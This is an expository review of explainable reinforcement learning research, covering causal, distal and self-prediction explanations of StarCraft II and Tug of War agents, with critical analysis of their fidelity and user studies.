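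But the template drops the numbers, so the viewer never learns that the agent had one depot or that three would have been enough. Because the graph is fixed, the answer to a question about depots names the same variables whether the agent has too few depots or plenty. The viewer learns only that depots help an army grow and that armies destroy things, which is true for any StarCraft II player.

### Predicting the next action from the equations

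To test whether the equations capture anything about the agent, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict its actions. For each equation, their algorithm computes

| current value − predicted next value |

and predicts the action whose equation has the largest gap. Suppose the equations predict three depots, two barracks and 23 army units in the state above. The gaps are 2, 0 and 1, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will build a depot.

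Madumal and colleagues assume that the agent is trying to follow the optimal policy and will take whichever action does most to correct its current position, which they call an approximation. As printed, the rule also ignores the sign of the gap, so it treats an agent with two depots too many the same as one with two too few. It compares raw counts, too, so a gap of five soldiers in an army of 22 outweighs a gap of two depots, even if the missing depots matter more.

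With linear regression, the rule nevertheless predicted 94.7% of the StarCraft II agent's actions. The same method was much less accurate on five standard test problems, ranging from 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot to 83.8% for balancing a pole on a cart. The walking robot has continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately. Madumal and colleagues attribute the good result on StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure. A more flexible neural network did slightly worse on StarCraft II (91.4%) and took about 23 times as long to train.

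The 94.7% would be less impressive if the agent mostly repeated one action, as would the later decision tree's 97%. Madumal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took its most common action.

### What viewers learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30 that differed in the explanations they received. Everyone watched five 15-second clips from a match against the game's built-in opponent. Those who received explanations could ask why, or why not, about any action, and causal answers came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. All participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none, for a maximum of 16.

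| Explanation | Mean score | Mean if "I don't know" earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the video | 8.53 | 8.47 |
| Relevant variable ("this action is likely to increase that variable") | 8.97 | 8.93 |
| Causal, with the detailed game commands added to the graph | 10.20 | 10.10 |
| Causal, as described above | 10.90 | 10.90 |

The plain causal explanation beat no explanation by 2.40 points (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanation by 1.97 points (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its results table must be right, since the groups were the same size and the larger difference should have the smaller p-value. The detailed causal version was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097), so adding detail did not clearly help.

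Answering "I don't know" to all eight questions would have scored 8, barely less than the average for people who saw only the video. Hardly anyone chose that answer, though. The small differences between the two columns of means imply about six such answers out of 960. The scores are therefore almost exactly twice the number of correct predictions, and accuracy rose from about 53% without an explanation to 68% with the plain causal one. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 0.5 to 4.3 points for the gain over no explanation.

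On five-point scales, people also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones. Compared with the video alone, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher. Ratings of how well people understood did not differ significantly in either comparison, although the causal group predicted better. Trust did not change significantly either, and Madumal and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent is not a trustworthy player.

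*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* later tested these causal explanations against no explanation in a study of 90 people. In the same game, people got 53% of predictions right with the explanations and 38% without. The gains on the two custom maps were smaller and not significant, at 71% against 62% on the rescue map and 50% against 46% on the collaborative one. Whether the gain in the original game is significant depends on the test. Treating every prediction as independent gives p = 0.019, but each person made four predictions, which may not be independent, and a t-test on people's scores gives p = 0.056. The benefit in the original game is probably real, but two studies are not much evidence that it extends to other tasks.

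Some of the improvement in participants' predictions may have come from learning the game rather than learning about the agent. Participants in the first study rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average, so many of them may not have known that depots allow a larger army. Someone who learns this from the explanations will predict almost any sensible player better. A fifth group that read a one-page guide to the rules, with no mention of this agent, would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the game. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (p = 0.45), which is some evidence that knowing the game mattered little, but the reduced game differs enough from the normal one that experience may not have helped much.

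### Learning the graph instead of drawing it

Madumal and colleagues describe their method's need for a causal graph supplied in advance as a weakness, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it as the shortcoming of their work. If researchers specify the graph's connections themselves, explanations can cite only connections the researchers already believed in.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the causal graph's arrows from data. The arrows run from the state variables and action at one step to the state variables at the next. The graph includes an arrow only if a statistical test shows that the earlier variable still helps to predict the later one when all the other earlier variables are known. A neural network then learns how much weight each cause has under each action. Dropping the low-weight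 causes gives an action influence model without a hand-drawn graph.

In an artificial environment full of misleading correlations, this procedure recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for learned weights without the statistical tests. On a StarCraft II task, using only the weights also produced chains in which the number of supply depots simply grows with time. A fixed map encourages this confusion between elapsed time and real causes.

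In the StarCraft II task, a mini-game called Build-Marine, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many Marines as possible, and there is no enemy. The learned graph contained several of the game's actual rules, for instance that a barracks requires a depot and that units cost money. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather it. Yu and colleagues think the agent had not tried building extra workers often enough for the data to show the effect.

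The graph describes the game incorrectly, but the missing arrow may be more useful than a correct one as evidence about the agent, because Yu and colleagues also used the learned model to generate simulated experience for training the policy. An agent that practises in a simulation where workers bring in no money has little reason to build them. A person drawing the graph would have added the arrow and hidden this flaw in the simulation. However, the policy is a separate network, so the graph describes what the agent trained on and may not match the rule it learned.

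People still have to choose the variables. StarCraft II's interface offers hundreds, too many for the statistical tests, so Yu and colleagues picked six. The choice of variables may matter more than the arrows between them. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) compares planning programs on two artificial causal graphs. When the variables were given, a program that learned the arrows got none wrong on the smaller graph and an average of 3.3 wrong on the larger, including some it missed. When a similar program had to learn the variables too, it got an average of 7.9 wrong on the smaller graph and 62 on the larger.

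In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drop the action labels altogether. They argue that action influence models suit strategy games poorly. Attacking units can do little except attack, so the arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" is present whenever they are destroying the base, and it adds little to what a viewer can see in the video. Many units also act at once, which makes it hard to assign an arrow to a single action.

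Their variables, which experts chose, are the counts of each unit type on both sides. For each pair, a statistical model estimates how one count affects the change in the other while holding the remaining counts fixed, and the arrow stays only if the effect clearly differs from zero. The model also includes elapsed time, which guards against linking counts that merely change at the same stage of the game. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MicroRTS, a much simpler strategy game than StarCraft II. On a reduced version of it, causal models built from the state features and actions predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, against 80.3% for a decision tree. They counted only the states in which the model included a cause for the action.

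They also asked eight experienced strategy gamers to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the causal graphs, and four of eight were correct without them. The comparison group saw SHAP values, which divide credit for a prediction among the input features, and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. Their criticism also partly applies to their own graphs, since one example arrow, from barracks to light units, shows that more barracks can produce more light units, which is also a rule of the game.

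### A good action and the agent's reason for it

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that their equations are linear. The equation for army size gives every additional depot the same effect, but without a barracks the agent cannot train any soldiers, however many depots it has. The flexible neural network was able to represent this but predicted no better, perhaps because the agent rarely gets into such positions. But a "why not" answer refers to a state the agent was not in, where a linear approximation can fail without lowering the prediction score.

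The Melbourne group itself raises the most serious objection in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The group writes that the structural equations model the environment, not the agent's policy, so the explanations give a reason an action would be a good idea, which may not be the reason the agent chose it. An agent that builds a depot every 40 seconds, whatever the situation, would get the same explanation as one that checks whether it is running out of room for soldiers. The objection is a little too strong for the equations, because their fitted numbers partly reflect the agent's habits, but it applies fully to the explanatory sentences, which leave those numbers out.

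Learning the graph does not solve this, because even a perfectly accurate graph of the game may not show what the agent relies on. In one experiment, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a causal model of the environment alongside the policy and cites the explanations' agreement with physics as a strength of the model. That agreement suggests the model describes the environment correctly, but an agent may have learned to rely on something else. Zhang and colleagues explicitly intend their graphs to match the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

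In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) study the agent more directly by adding random changes to a trained policy's actions as it runs. They record the effect on the total reward and learn a small causal model that responds to such changes in roughly the same way. Because the changes are random, an effect on the reward is not just a coincidence of timing. They used the method to find biases and failures in agents that control a pendulum or a robot playing table tennis. It explains why a policy succeeds or fails, but not why the policy chose a particular action.

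In the barracks example, the explanation contrasts one depot with three and implies that with three the agent would have built a barracks. A researcher could easily test this directly by giving the trained network the same state with S = 3 and checking which action it selects. Twelve workers and three depots is an ordinary position, so the network is unlikely to behave strangely. If it still ordered a depot, the explanation would be wrong about the agent, even though depots do make room for a larger army. Madumal and colleagues do not report such a test.

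## Explaining an action by the later action it enables

The Melbourne group's causal explanations depend on decisions that the agent makes later, but they don't predict those decisions. *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020) adds to these explanations a later action that the current action makes possible. It also replaces the structural equations, which describe the game more than the policy, with a model of the agent's own choices. The paper also appeared as *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

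### How people explain an agent in their own words

The idea came from a study of how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people recruited online watched an agent play StarCraft II. Ten received no explanations, ten received explanations based on the state and the action, and ten received causal explanations. They then watched new clips, predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation of its behaviour. Each person did this eight times, which gave 240 explanations in total.

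The researchers coded each passage by the kind of concept it contained. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the state, such as the number of depots. The third most frequent code was "temporal", which Madumal and colleagues interpret as references to future actions. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Participants in all three groups used causal language, including the group that had seen only video.

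This is fairly weak evidence that people naturally explain actions by what they enable. The temporal code covers any reference to time, and its sample sentence includes "right away", so some passages may only be about timing. The participants had also just been asked to predict the next action, which probably encouraged them to write about the future.

People may explain anyone's actions this way. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, propose that people generally explain actions by goals, and goals by higher goals or temporary states. A spectator with this habit would write "so that it can attack" whether or not the agent's network represents a future attack. The 240 explanations are therefore a reasonable guide to what kind of explanation people will find natural, but they are not evidence about the agent.

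### Opportunity chains and distal actions

In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. The psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure use the term for one of five types of causal chain. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes overnight, and someone slips on the ice. The storm made the accident possible without making it likely. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, contrasts this with an "unfolding" chain, in which the earlier event strongly constrains the later one. Building a barracks fits the description of an opportunity chain because it allows the agent to train Marines but doesn't force it to.

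"Distal" means remote. In the psychological literature the distal event is the early one, here the storm, but Madumal and colleagues use the word for a future event. They define a distal action as the action that depends most on the agent carrying out its current action. If the agent is building a barracks, the distal action could be training Marines, which the game does not allow until a barracks exists. Madumal and colleagues do not define a measure of this dependence.

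### A tree, a graph and a sequence predictor

The distal explanation model has three parts. One is a decision tree that serves as a surrogate for the policy. While the agent trains, an algorithm saves the state and the chosen action at every step, then fits the tree to predict the action from the state. The researchers keep it to one end point, or leaf, per action, because a large tree would give explanations with too many conditions. For the StarCraft II agent, the published thresholds give these rules:

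| Army units | Barracks | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build a barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build a supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train a Marine |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

The tree uses only two of the task's nine variables. Because it has one leaf per action, it also cannot represent an agent that takes the same action for different reasons in different situations.

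The second part is the hand-drawn causal graph from the group's earlier action influence models, which now works as a filter. To explain an action, the method lists the variables that the tree tested on the way to that action. It keeps only those that lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. For a depot, the tree tests army size and barracks, but the chain runs from depots to army size to units and buildings destroyed. Barracks drop out, and the explanation becomes: because the agent has four army units, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (In the paper's version of this example the agent has one barracks, for which the tree would predict another barracks and not a depot, so the example only illustrates the format.)

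The filter removes the wrong variable here. In the tree, only the number of barracks separates building a depot from building a barracks, but the filter drops it because building a depot doesn't change it. A fact can be a reason for a choice without being affected by that choice. People take an umbrella because it is raining, though the umbrella has no effect on the rain. The remaining reason, a small army, would equally explain building a barracks.

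Like the earlier method, the filter also needs a correct causal graph. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review of the field, calls building a full causal graph an open problem, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one by hand may be infeasible in larger domains.

The third part predicts the distal action. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and can carry information forward from earlier steps. This one is small, with a hidden layer of 10 units. It computes

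ŷ = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

where each x is a state together with the action the agent took in it, and ŷ is the predicted distal action and its expected cumulative reward. If the predicted action belongs to the causal chain of the current action, the method adds it to the explanation.

The network is trained to predict the next action in the recording that lies on the causal chain. It therefore learns which action tends to follow the current one, whether or not that action depends on it. If an agent happened to attack after every new depot, the network would learn to predict "attack", although the existing army could have attacked without the depot. The claim that one action enables another therefore comes from the graph, and the network only selects among the actions that the graph allows. For "train a Marine", the only different action further along the chain is "attack", so there is almost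 nothing to select.

The paper's accuracy results cover the tree but not this network, so it is unclear how often the named distal action is right. The explanations also leave out the expected reward. Some other methods do give people a similar number, such as one in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that reports an action's probability of success.

### "Why not build a barracks?"

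The tree also changes how the method constructs counterfactuals. Suppose the agent has at most five army units and three barracks, and it builds a depot. Someone asks why it didn't build another barracks. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Find the tests that led to the depot: army size is at most 5, and barracks number more than 2.
2. Start with the test nearest the leaf, and move the state just past its threshold. The threshold is 2 and the step is 0.01, so the number of barracks changes from 3 to 1.99.
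3. Use the tree to predict the action in the altered state. It predicts "build a barracks", which is the action in the question.
4. Take the variables that the tree tested for this new prediction and keep those on the causal chain from barracks to the reward.
5. Contrast the actual and altered values, 3 and 1.99, and add the goal of destroying units and buildings.

Army size also remains after step 4, but the paper reports only the barracks, presumably because army size is the same in both states. An agent can't have 1.99 barracks, so the answer means "it had three barracks, and with two or fewer it would have built another".

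This improves on the structural equations. In the earlier worked example, it was hard to tell where the counterfactual value of three depots came from. Here the value is a threshold in a model of the agent's choices, and anyone with access to the agent's network can check it by changing the number of barracks in the network's input. Madumal and colleagues test how well the tree predicts the agent's actions, but they do not report whether the network would switch actions in these altered states.

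The algorithm can also fail to find an answer because it changes only one threshold at a time. That is enough for the depot example. But suppose the agent attacks with 20 army units and three barracks, and someone asks why it didn't build a fourth barracks. According to the tree, it would build one only if it had both a smaller army and fewer barracks. Lowering the army to 18 gives "train a Marine" and lowering it to 5 gives "build a depot", so no single change leads to building a barracks.

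### Two explanations for training a Marine

The paper compares its new explanations with the old ones for an agent that has 10 army units and trains a Marine. The question is again why the agent didn't build a barracks.

- **Causal explanation:** training a Marine is more desirable, to have more army units, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.
- **Distal explanation:** the number of army units is below the optimal number, 18, so training a Marine is more desirable, to enable an attack, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

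The distal version adds a number and a future action. The number is useful because a viewer who knows that this agent trains until it has 18 units and then attacks can predict a lot of its behaviour. The causal version omits the number, so it would be equally true of an agent that attacked with five units or fifty.

The question was why the agent trained a Marine instead of building, but the printed sentence uses 18, which separates training from attacking in the tree. The sentence therefore explains why the agent trained a Marine instead of attacking. The number that separates training from building is 5. The algorithm finds it, and the paper reports 10 against 5 as the contrast for this question.

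The words "optimal" and "enable" are also too strong. The 18 comes from fitting a tree to the agent's choices, so it describes when this agent usually switches to attacking and doesn't show that 18 is the best army size. A barracks enables Marines because the game requires one to train them, but an agent with 10 army units can already attack. Waiting for 18 is this agent's habit, which a viewer who doesn't know StarCraft II could easily mistake for a rule of the game.

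### Why the small tree matched the agent better

Madumal and colleagues measured fidelity as the percentage of the agent's actions that a model predicted correctly over 100 episodes after training. They compared the small tree with the structural equations and with a tree that could grow until every leaf contained only one action. For the equations, the table gives the best result from three fitting methods.

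| Task | Structural equations | Small tree | Unconstrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.36% | 86.04% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.83% | 97.10% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.66% | 86.75% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.44% | 86.19% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.82% | 72.91% |
| Two-legged walking robot | 56.9% | 67.99% | 69.28% |

The small tree did better than the equations on every task, though only slightly on the spacecraft task. The unconstrained tree did 11 points worse than the small one on StarCraft II, which is surprising because a larger tree can represent everything a smaller one can, so it should match its training data at least as well.

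The likely reason is that the training data differ from the test data. The algorithm saved the agent's choices throughout training, while the agent was still exploring and its policy was still changing. A tree that grows until every leaf is pure also fits those early choices, many of which the trained agent would no longer make. The small tree has only three tests, so it can capture only the most common pattern. Madumal and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but refitting both trees on episodes recorded after training would be an easy way to check it. If it is right, most of the gap should disappear.

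They conclude that limiting the tree's size reduces accuracy only slightly. This holds for their comparison, but they report results for only the smallest and largest trees. A tree with eight or sixteen leaves might match the agent better than either and still be readable.

### The study with 90 people

Madumal and colleagues then tested the explanations on 90 people, using the reduced StarCraft II game, the rescue map and the collaborative map. Each person saw all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, and the pairings varied between people. After watching clips and asking "why" or "why not" questions, participants watched four new clips and chose among three actions or "I don't know". Each pairing of scenario and explanation type had 30 people, so each percentage below should represent 120 answers.

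| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced StarCraft II game | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Guessing among the three actions would be right about 33% of the time, or 40 times out of 120. In the reduced game, people without explanations got 46 of 120 right, so they may have learned almost nothing from the video.

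Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, by 22 points in the reduced game (p < 0.001). But they were not significantly better than causal explanations in the reduced game (p = 0.297) or on the rescue map (p = 0.095). The paper gives two values for causal explanations in the reduced game, 0.53 in one comparison and 0.50 in another. The correct value must be 0.53, because 64 of 120 answers were correct. The reported p-value also matches 64 correct answers, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

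In the group's earlier study of 120 people, participants given causal explanations predicted correctly about 68% of the time in the same game, more than participants given distal explanations did in this study. Results differed as much between studies as between types of explanation. The two studies used different clips and participants, so the percentages can be compared only within each study.

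The clear gain over causal explanations came on the collaborative map, with 81% against 50% (p < 0.001). However, participants there answered "What would you do next?" instead of predicting the agent's action, and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent. The task is to construct buildings in an order that ends in an elite unit, so someone who learns which step enables which will know what to do. The result is therefore good evidence that distal explanations help people cooperate with an agent, but much weaker evidence that they help people understand how the agent decides, because a printed list of the building order might have worked as well. Madumal and colleagues say the reason for the large gain needs further investigation.

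Unlike causal explanations, distal explanations include both thresholds from the tree and a future action. No group in the study received only one of these, so the results cannot show which one helped. In the reduced game, the threshold of 18 seems more useful for prediction than the information that soldiers can attack.

Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. On the collaborative map, about twice as many gave the top score to distal explanations as to the other explanations for completeness, sufficient detail, satisfaction and understanding (42% versus 19% for understanding). In the reduced game, only the difference in sufficient detail was significant, and on the rescue map no difference was.

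Madumal and colleagues write that the ratings mirror the prediction results. This is true when comparing explanation types, but not when comparing scenarios. With distal explanations, people in the reduced game got 60% of answers right, and 46% of their ratings for understanding were top scores. On the rescue map, people got 80% right, but only 35% of their ratings were top scores. This fits Towers and colleagues' finding that people's sense of understanding poorly predicts their accuracy.

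### Does a matching tree give the network's reasons?

The tree predicts the same action as the network 97.36% of the time, but its published rules could not play a match from the start. With no soldiers, depots or barracks, the rules call for a barracks, which the game doesn't allow before the first depot. They call for a depot only when there are more than two barracks. Even with the buildings in place, the rules would not train a first Marine, because they call for training only when there are already more than five army units. The real agent must get past both points, so the tree must be wrong there. These steps are probably a small share of a match, so they can fit within the 2.64% of actions that the tree gets wrong.

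Studies of other surrogates have also found a gap between how often a surrogate matches an agent's actions and how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a simple statistical model that matched 82.9% of an agent's actions in Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched only 54.7% of an agent's actions but played better than the agent. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar problem with networks that predict numbers, where simple surrogates closely matched some networks but missed what made those networks more accurate than simpler models.

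Some agents are also trivial to match because they repeat a single action. *ReShap* (2026), which tests readable surrogates on Atari games, had to leave out two results because each agent's recorded play contained only one action.

A perfect match would be stronger evidence, if it covered all possible states. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the usual kind of fidelity, measured on examples, from functional equivalence. For a surrogate g and an original model h, equivalence means

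g(x) = h(x) for every x in the domain of interest.

A tree equivalent to the network would give correct counterfactuals, because it would match the network even in states that never occurred in the recordings. The Melbourne tree is not guaranteed to match the network in those states. Its counterfactuals often concern states near a threshold, where a small error in the threshold can make the answer wrong.

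Even a tree that always gave the same answers as the network could compute them differently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for robot-control models that write out their reasoning before they act. It calls a model mechanistically faithful if the stated reasons are causal mediators of the action, meaning that the model computes the action through them. The check is to change the reasons and see whether the action changes. Madumal and colleagues fitted their tree after the fact, so it plays no part in the network's computation. The tree's test for 18 army units can describe one of the network's reasons only if something inside the network plays the same role.

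Researchers could first test that by feeding the network states that differ only in army size, from 10 to 25, and recording where its preferred action changes from training units to attacking. If it changes near 18, the threshold, which is the most informative number in the distal explanation, is a real property of the policy and not a side effect of elapsed time. This test needs only the trained network and a few minutes of computing. Researchers could then look for a signal inside the network that tracks army size, alter that signal while leaving the input alone, and check whether the action changes.

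## Predicted futures as reasons, and people looking for an agent's faults

Finding a signal for army size inside a trained network is hard, and there may not be one. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) of Oregon State University avoid the search by building an agent that must forecast named future events before it makes a decision. It predicts, for example, how much damage each type of unit will do to each base, and computes its Q-values from these forecasts alone. They tested it on Tug of War, the two-lane game in which the agent buys production buildings and the units fight by themselves.

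### Forecasts of named quantities

A Q-value is a forecast of future reward. A general value function applies the same idea to any quantity that researchers can measure at each step. For a measured quantity fᵢ, it is

Gᵢ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is the expected discounted total of fᵢ if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Let fᵢ be the damage that enemy Immortals (tough units with slow, heavy shots) do to the agent's top base in one wave. Gᵢ then forecasts the damage they will do to it over the rest of the game. The discount factor for Tug of War is 0.9999, so later waves count almost fully.

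The main Tug of War agent makes 17 forecasts. Twelve cover the damage each of the three unit types will do to each of the four bases. Four cover which base will have the lowest health at the end, and the last covers whether the game will run for its full 40 waves. A larger version makes 131 forecasts, which also cover money, surviving units and the damage each unit type does to the others.

A second network, the combining function C, turns the forecasts into a Q-value:

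Q(s, a) = C(G₁(s, a), …, Gₙ(s, a))

Lin and colleagues call this design embedded self-prediction, because the forecasts sit inside the Q-value and predict the results of the agent's own future play. The definition is circular. The forecasts depend on what the agent will do later, which depends on its Q-values, which depend on the forecasts. Training therefore improves both networks a little at a time. After a recorded step from s to s′, the algorithm moves each forecast towards

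fᵢ + γ Gᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. It updates the Q-value by ordinary Q-learning.

The Q-learning update changes only the combining network, which protects the meaning of the forecasts. If errors in predicting the reward also adjusted the forecasting network, the number labelled "damage from Immortals" might gradually come to represent something else that helps predict a win.

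Lin and colleagues prove that a version of their method that stores its values in tables learns the best policy and nearly correct forecasts if the measured quantities carry enough information and training covers every situation often enough. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but ordinary deep Q-learning has no such guarantee either.

### Turning two sets of forecasts into a short list of reasons

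Suppose the agent prefers action A to action B. Each forecast differs between the two by

Δᵢ = Gᵢ(s, A) − Gᵢ(s, B)

A large difference in a forecast does not by itself explain the agent's choice, because that forecast may have little effect on the output of the combining network, C. If C were a weighted sum, multiplying each difference by its weight would give its contribution. But C is a neural network, so a forecast's effect can depend on its own level and on the other forecasts.

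Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It starts from B's forecasts and moves in a straight line to A's. Along the way it records how steeply C rises or falls with each forecast, and the average slope θᵢ becomes that forecast's weight. The contributions then add up to the gap between the two Q-values:

Q(s, A) − Q(s, B) = θ₁Δ₁ + θ₂Δ₂ + … + θₙΔₙ

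For a small invented example, let A be buying Marines for the top lane and B buying Banelings (units that explode on contact) for the bottom lane. The agent makes four forecasts, each a share of a base's health, and combines them as

C = 0.5 − 0.5x₁² + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.2x₄

| Forecast | A | B | Difference | Average slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: damage to own top base by Immortals | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.30 |
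| x₂: damage to enemy bottom base by Banelings | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.12 |
| x₃: damage to enemy top base by Marines | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| x₄: damage to own bottom base by Marines | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

The slope for x₁ is −x₁, which moves from −0.8 to −0.2 and so averages −0.5. The Q-values are 0.58 for A and 0.38 for B, and the four contributions add up to the difference of 0.20.

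A full table of 131 forecasts would overwhelm most people, so Lin and colleagues also compute a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of contributions in favour of A that outweighs all the contributions against it. Here the contributions against A total 0.16, so the first row is enough. The explanation is that the agent bought Marines for the top lane because it forecast less damage there from Immortals. If the first contribution had been only 0.12, the set would also have needed the third row.

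The short version leaves out the reasons in favor of B. A viewer who sees only the first row doesn't learn that the agent gave up some damage to the enemy's bottom base. Lin and colleagues mark the minimal set on a bar chart of all the contributions, so a viewer can still see the rest.

### What the design guarantees

Unlike the Melbourne group's decision tree, these forecasts are part of how the agent decides, because the combining network has no other input. In the example, replacing B's forecast of 0.8 for Immortal damage with A's 0.2 raises B's Q-value from 0.38 to 0.68, and the agent would buy Banelings instead. This meets the stricter standard from the robot-control work, that changing the stated reason must change the action. Researchers can check this using the agent's own network, whereas a surrogate needs separate evidence.

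The method's division of credit among the forecasts is less certain. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its weights, multiplied by the differences, add up to the gap in Q-values. But a weight of ⅔ on x₃ and zero on everything else also gives 0.20, so it would count as sound even though it is plainly wrong about the network.

Integrated gradients is much better because it uses the network's actual slopes. But when forecasts interact, the credit each one gets depends on the path taken, and the straight line is only one possible path. Suppose C multiplies two forecasts, and both rise from 0 to 1. The straight line gives each half the credit, while raising the first and then the second gives all of it to the second. A researcher who wants to know whether the top reason determined the agent's choice can swap that one forecast, as in the example.

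Both networks also remain opaque. In Tug of War the combining network has four layers, and the slopes describe it only between two actions, so they don't give a general rule for how much the agent would sacrifice to save a base. The forecasting network has another four layers, and the explanation doesn't show what in the state led to a forecast. An agent that forecasts heavy damage from Immortals might be responding to the number of Immortals, its own lack of Marines or the wave number. A viewer will probably assume the cause is too few Marines, which may be true, but the explanation doesn't show it.

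The forecasts can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues checked them against simulations of the rest of the game from a set of test states. By the end of training, the average squared error was small. But the test states came from the agent's own games, so this is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate in positions the agent rarely reaches. The 131-forecast agent also sometimes forecast a negative number of surviving units.

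A negative number of soldiers is impossible, but if the agent used that prediction to calculate the Q-value, it was part of the agent's reason. An explanation that includes it is therefore right about the agent but wrong about the game. The Melbourne group's causal sentences have the opposite weakness, since they can describe the game correctly while misstating the agent's reasons.

### Playing strength and two lost games

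Forcing every decision through 17 numbers might make an agent play worse, so Lin and colleagues compared the design with two ordinary deep Q-learning agents over ten training runs each. One had the same two-part network but was not trained on the forecasts. The other fed the game state directly into the combining network.

In Tug of War, the agent with 17 forecasts consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, and its results were more stable than those of the ordinary agents. The agent with the same 17-number bottleneck but no forecast training consistently failed to learn. With 131 numbers it learned, but more slowly than its counterpart with forecasts. On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the results of all the agents were statistically indistinguishable.

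So the design did not visibly weaken the agent's play, but the agent's advantage in Tug of War may come from extra information. The forecasting agent learns from damage figures after every wave, while the ordinary agents learn only from a win or a loss at the end of a game. The win rate also covers only games against the single opponent that the agent trained with.

Lin and colleagues then examined individual decisions. In one game, enemy Immortals threatened the agent's top base, and the agent bought four Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the top lane. It predicted that Immortals would do almost no damage to the top base after this purchase, but 80% damage if it spent the money on the bottom lane instead. This difference contributed most to the agent's preference for the top lane, which fits the game's rules, since Marines beat Immortals.

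The lost games are more informative. In one, an opponent the agent had never trained against sent a large force down the bottom lane. The agent had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, enough to defend itself, but it bought only one Baneling building and lost its bottom base. Lin and colleagues compared this with buying two Marine and four Baneling buildings for the same lane. The forecasts favoured the larger purchase for defending the bottom base, but the agent chose the smaller one because the damage its own Banelings were predicted to do in the top lane contributed more to the decision.

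Lin and colleagues describe the agent as "planning" to save its money for more Banelings in the top lane. The numbers support only part of this description, because forecast damage in the top lane decided the comparison, but none of the 17 forecasts represents a future purchase. The explanation also doesn't establish which network was at fault. If the top-lane forecast was far too high, the error was in the forecasting network, but if it was about right, the combining network gave it too much weight. Simulating the rest of the game after each purchase would help distinguish these cases.

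The second loss followed the same pattern, again against an unfamiliar opponent. The agent's top base had about 35% of its health left, but the agent bought Banelings for the bottom lane. It predicted that an Immortal building in the top lane would reduce the damage to its base, but the damage it predicted to the enemy's bottom base outweighed this benefit. Lin and colleagues think the agent had overfit to its one training opponent. They found that before the first loss, the agent had probably never lost to a bottom-lane attack of that kind.

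The researchers who designed the game and the agent also interpreted these cases. They did not report testing whether anyone else would find the same faults.

### Reward bars and saliency maps for 124 people

Spectators can readily explain a player's actions as those of an AI even when the player is human. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) describes a study in which researchers showed people a StarCraft II match and told them that one player was an AI, although both were human. Participants generally believed this. One said that the player "must have been programmed to spam", and another, noticing human-like play, wondered whether the AI was trying to act like a human.

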